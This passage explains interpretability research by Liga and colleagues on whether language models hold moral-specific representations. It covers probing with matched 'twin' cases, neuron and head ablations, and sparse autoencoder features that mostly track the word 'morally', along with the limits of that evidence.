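This is good evidence that the information is widespread, but not that the models use it in all those places. The classifier may also have relied partly on topic, since phrases about etiquette mention hosts and parties more often than phrases about evidence. To separate the standard from the topic, the group wrote 23 matched pairs of cases, which they called twins. Both cases in a twin describe the same carelessness, but one endangers someone else and the other endangers only the person acting. For example, a driver sets off without fastening their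 child's seat belt in one case and their own in the other. A classifier trained on the main pairs identified the moral version in 90% of the twins. That test used the whole hidden state, so it doesn't show whether the output of random heads would also pass.

Changing this information had small effects on the verdict. In eight of the smaller models, Liga and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to find a direction for moral words. In seven of the eight, removing this direction or replacing it with the direction for another standard reduced the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11%, and had a smaller effect or none on the other pairs.

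The results for individual neurons were similar. Tens of thousands of neurons per model responded differently to moral and normative pairs, but such counts are hard to interpret because up to 1,900 neurons also distinguished moral pairs about care from other moral pairs. For a causal test, the group used half of the pairs to choose the 25 neurons in each layer that differed most between moral and normative pairs. On the other half, it replaced those neurons' activations with averages. In four Llama models, this reduced the moral preference by 5% to 9% and left the other preferences almost unchanged, but only when the prompt did not contain "morally". The other ten models showed no such effect.

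Even these neurons may not be specifically moral. On the twins, removing the neurons weakened the judgement about one's own seat belt roughly as much as the judgement about the child's. The neurons seem to respond to the kind of harm a phrase describes, whether or not anyone else suffers it.

The neurons that changed most consistently between the better and worse versions were largely the same for moral and normative pairs. A single direction, computed only from normative pairs, raised the models' evaluation of moral, normative and descriptive phrases. This suggests that the models have a distributed representation of good and bad that they use for many kinds of judgement, and a much weaker signal for which standard is being applied.

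### Learned features that follow the word "morally"

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for features spread over many neurons, so they might seem better suited to finding moral features. According to Liga and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2026) called SAE features moral if they correlated with moral dimensions in a labelled collection of texts. In 14 SAEs trained on seven of their models, Liga and colleagues also found between 37 and 222 features that distinguished moral from neutral prompts. To see what these features responded to, they replaced the last word of the prompts and measured the average activation of 91 such features in Llama 3.2 1B.

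| Content | Prompt ends in "morally" | Prompt ends in "typically" or similar |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Other norms | 0.108 | not tested |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

The features responded to neutral content followed by "morally" about two thirds as strongly as to moral content, and they barely activated on moral content without the word. The validated pairs gave the same result, with activation on descriptive pairs ending in "morally" at least 70% of that on moral pairs in every SAE. A researcher who looked only at the examples that activated these features most might easily have labelled them as moral judgement features.

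The SAEs also missed most of the difference between the two versions of a pair. If $d$ is the difference between the two hidden states and $\hat d$ is the difference between their reconstructions, the share that the SAE captures is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\|d - \hat d\|^2}{\|d\|^2}.$$

The vector $d - \hat d$ is the SAE's error on one version minus its error on the other. In the SAEs that Liga and colleagues examined closely, the difference within a pair made up 4% to 11% of the squared length of the hidden state, while the reconstruction error made up 16% to 29%. If the squared length of $d$ is 8 and that of $d - \hat d$ is 10, then $R^2 = 1 - 10/8 = -0.25$, so assuming no difference would be more accurate than using the reconstructions. On prompts with "morally", the average $R^2$ was below zero in 13 of the 14 SAEs. Without the word, the average ranged from 0.10 to 0.49.

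An SAE can therefore reconstruct a moral sentence fairly well and still miss what makes it better or worse than its counterpart. Failing to find features specific to moral content in an SAE is weak evidence about the model. The group did find some features that distinguished moral from normative pairs. When they selected these features on half of the pairs and removed them on the other half, the moral preference fell by 5% to 10% in four of ten SAEs for prompts without "morally", and other preferences changed little.

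### Overstating specificity and understating spread

These results suggest that the field's usual methods can overstate both how closely a component is tied to morality and how concentrated moral information is.

The evidence for exaggerated specificity is the stronger of the two. Liga and colleagues started with heads that passed a standard search, then showed that their apparent moral preference disappeared with better controls in 14 models. The earlier studies of moral and value neurons used other components and data, so this result does not refute them. But according to Liga and colleagues, most of those studies did not compare moral norms with other norms, so the neurons they found could equally well represent evaluation in general. Editing the ten heads to change a model's moral judgements would also change its judgements about manners and prudence.

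The case for spread is more mixed and depends on the kind of information. The kind of norm can be read almost anywhere in the attention heads, but altering that information has little effect on the verdict. The preference for the better version is not spread evenly over the model, because it depends much more on a small group of heads than on random ones, though most of it survives without them. Reblitz-Richardson reports from an earlier study that moral content was about equally readable from all the experts in a mixture of experts. This also suggests wide spread, but again only in the sense of readability.

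A small effect from removing moral-specific parts also has two possible explanations. The models may make little use of the distinction between moral and other norms when they judge a phrase, in which case 5% to 9% is close to the true size of the effect. Or the distinction may matter more but be spread across so many neurons that removing a few hundred leaves most of it intact. Removing larger and larger groups of these neurons would help distinguish the two explanations, with equally large groups chosen to separate two other kinds of norm as a control.

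### Short phrases and small models

The moral pairs are short English phrases with clear answers, and the score depends on the next word. A model that discusses a dilemma over several paragraphs may weigh intentions, consequences and exceptions in ways that this test can't detect. Liga and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned models plain text without their usual chat format, so even for those models the results show how they complete a sentence, not how they would answer a user.

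Larger models might organise moral judgement differently. Instruction tuning changed the heads in the two largest base models (8 and 14 billion parameters) less than those in most of the smaller ones, but seven base models are too few to establish a trend. Yu and colleagues studied models of up to 70 billion parameters, but their method finds directions and learned features and does not trace the heads and neurons that produce a verdict.
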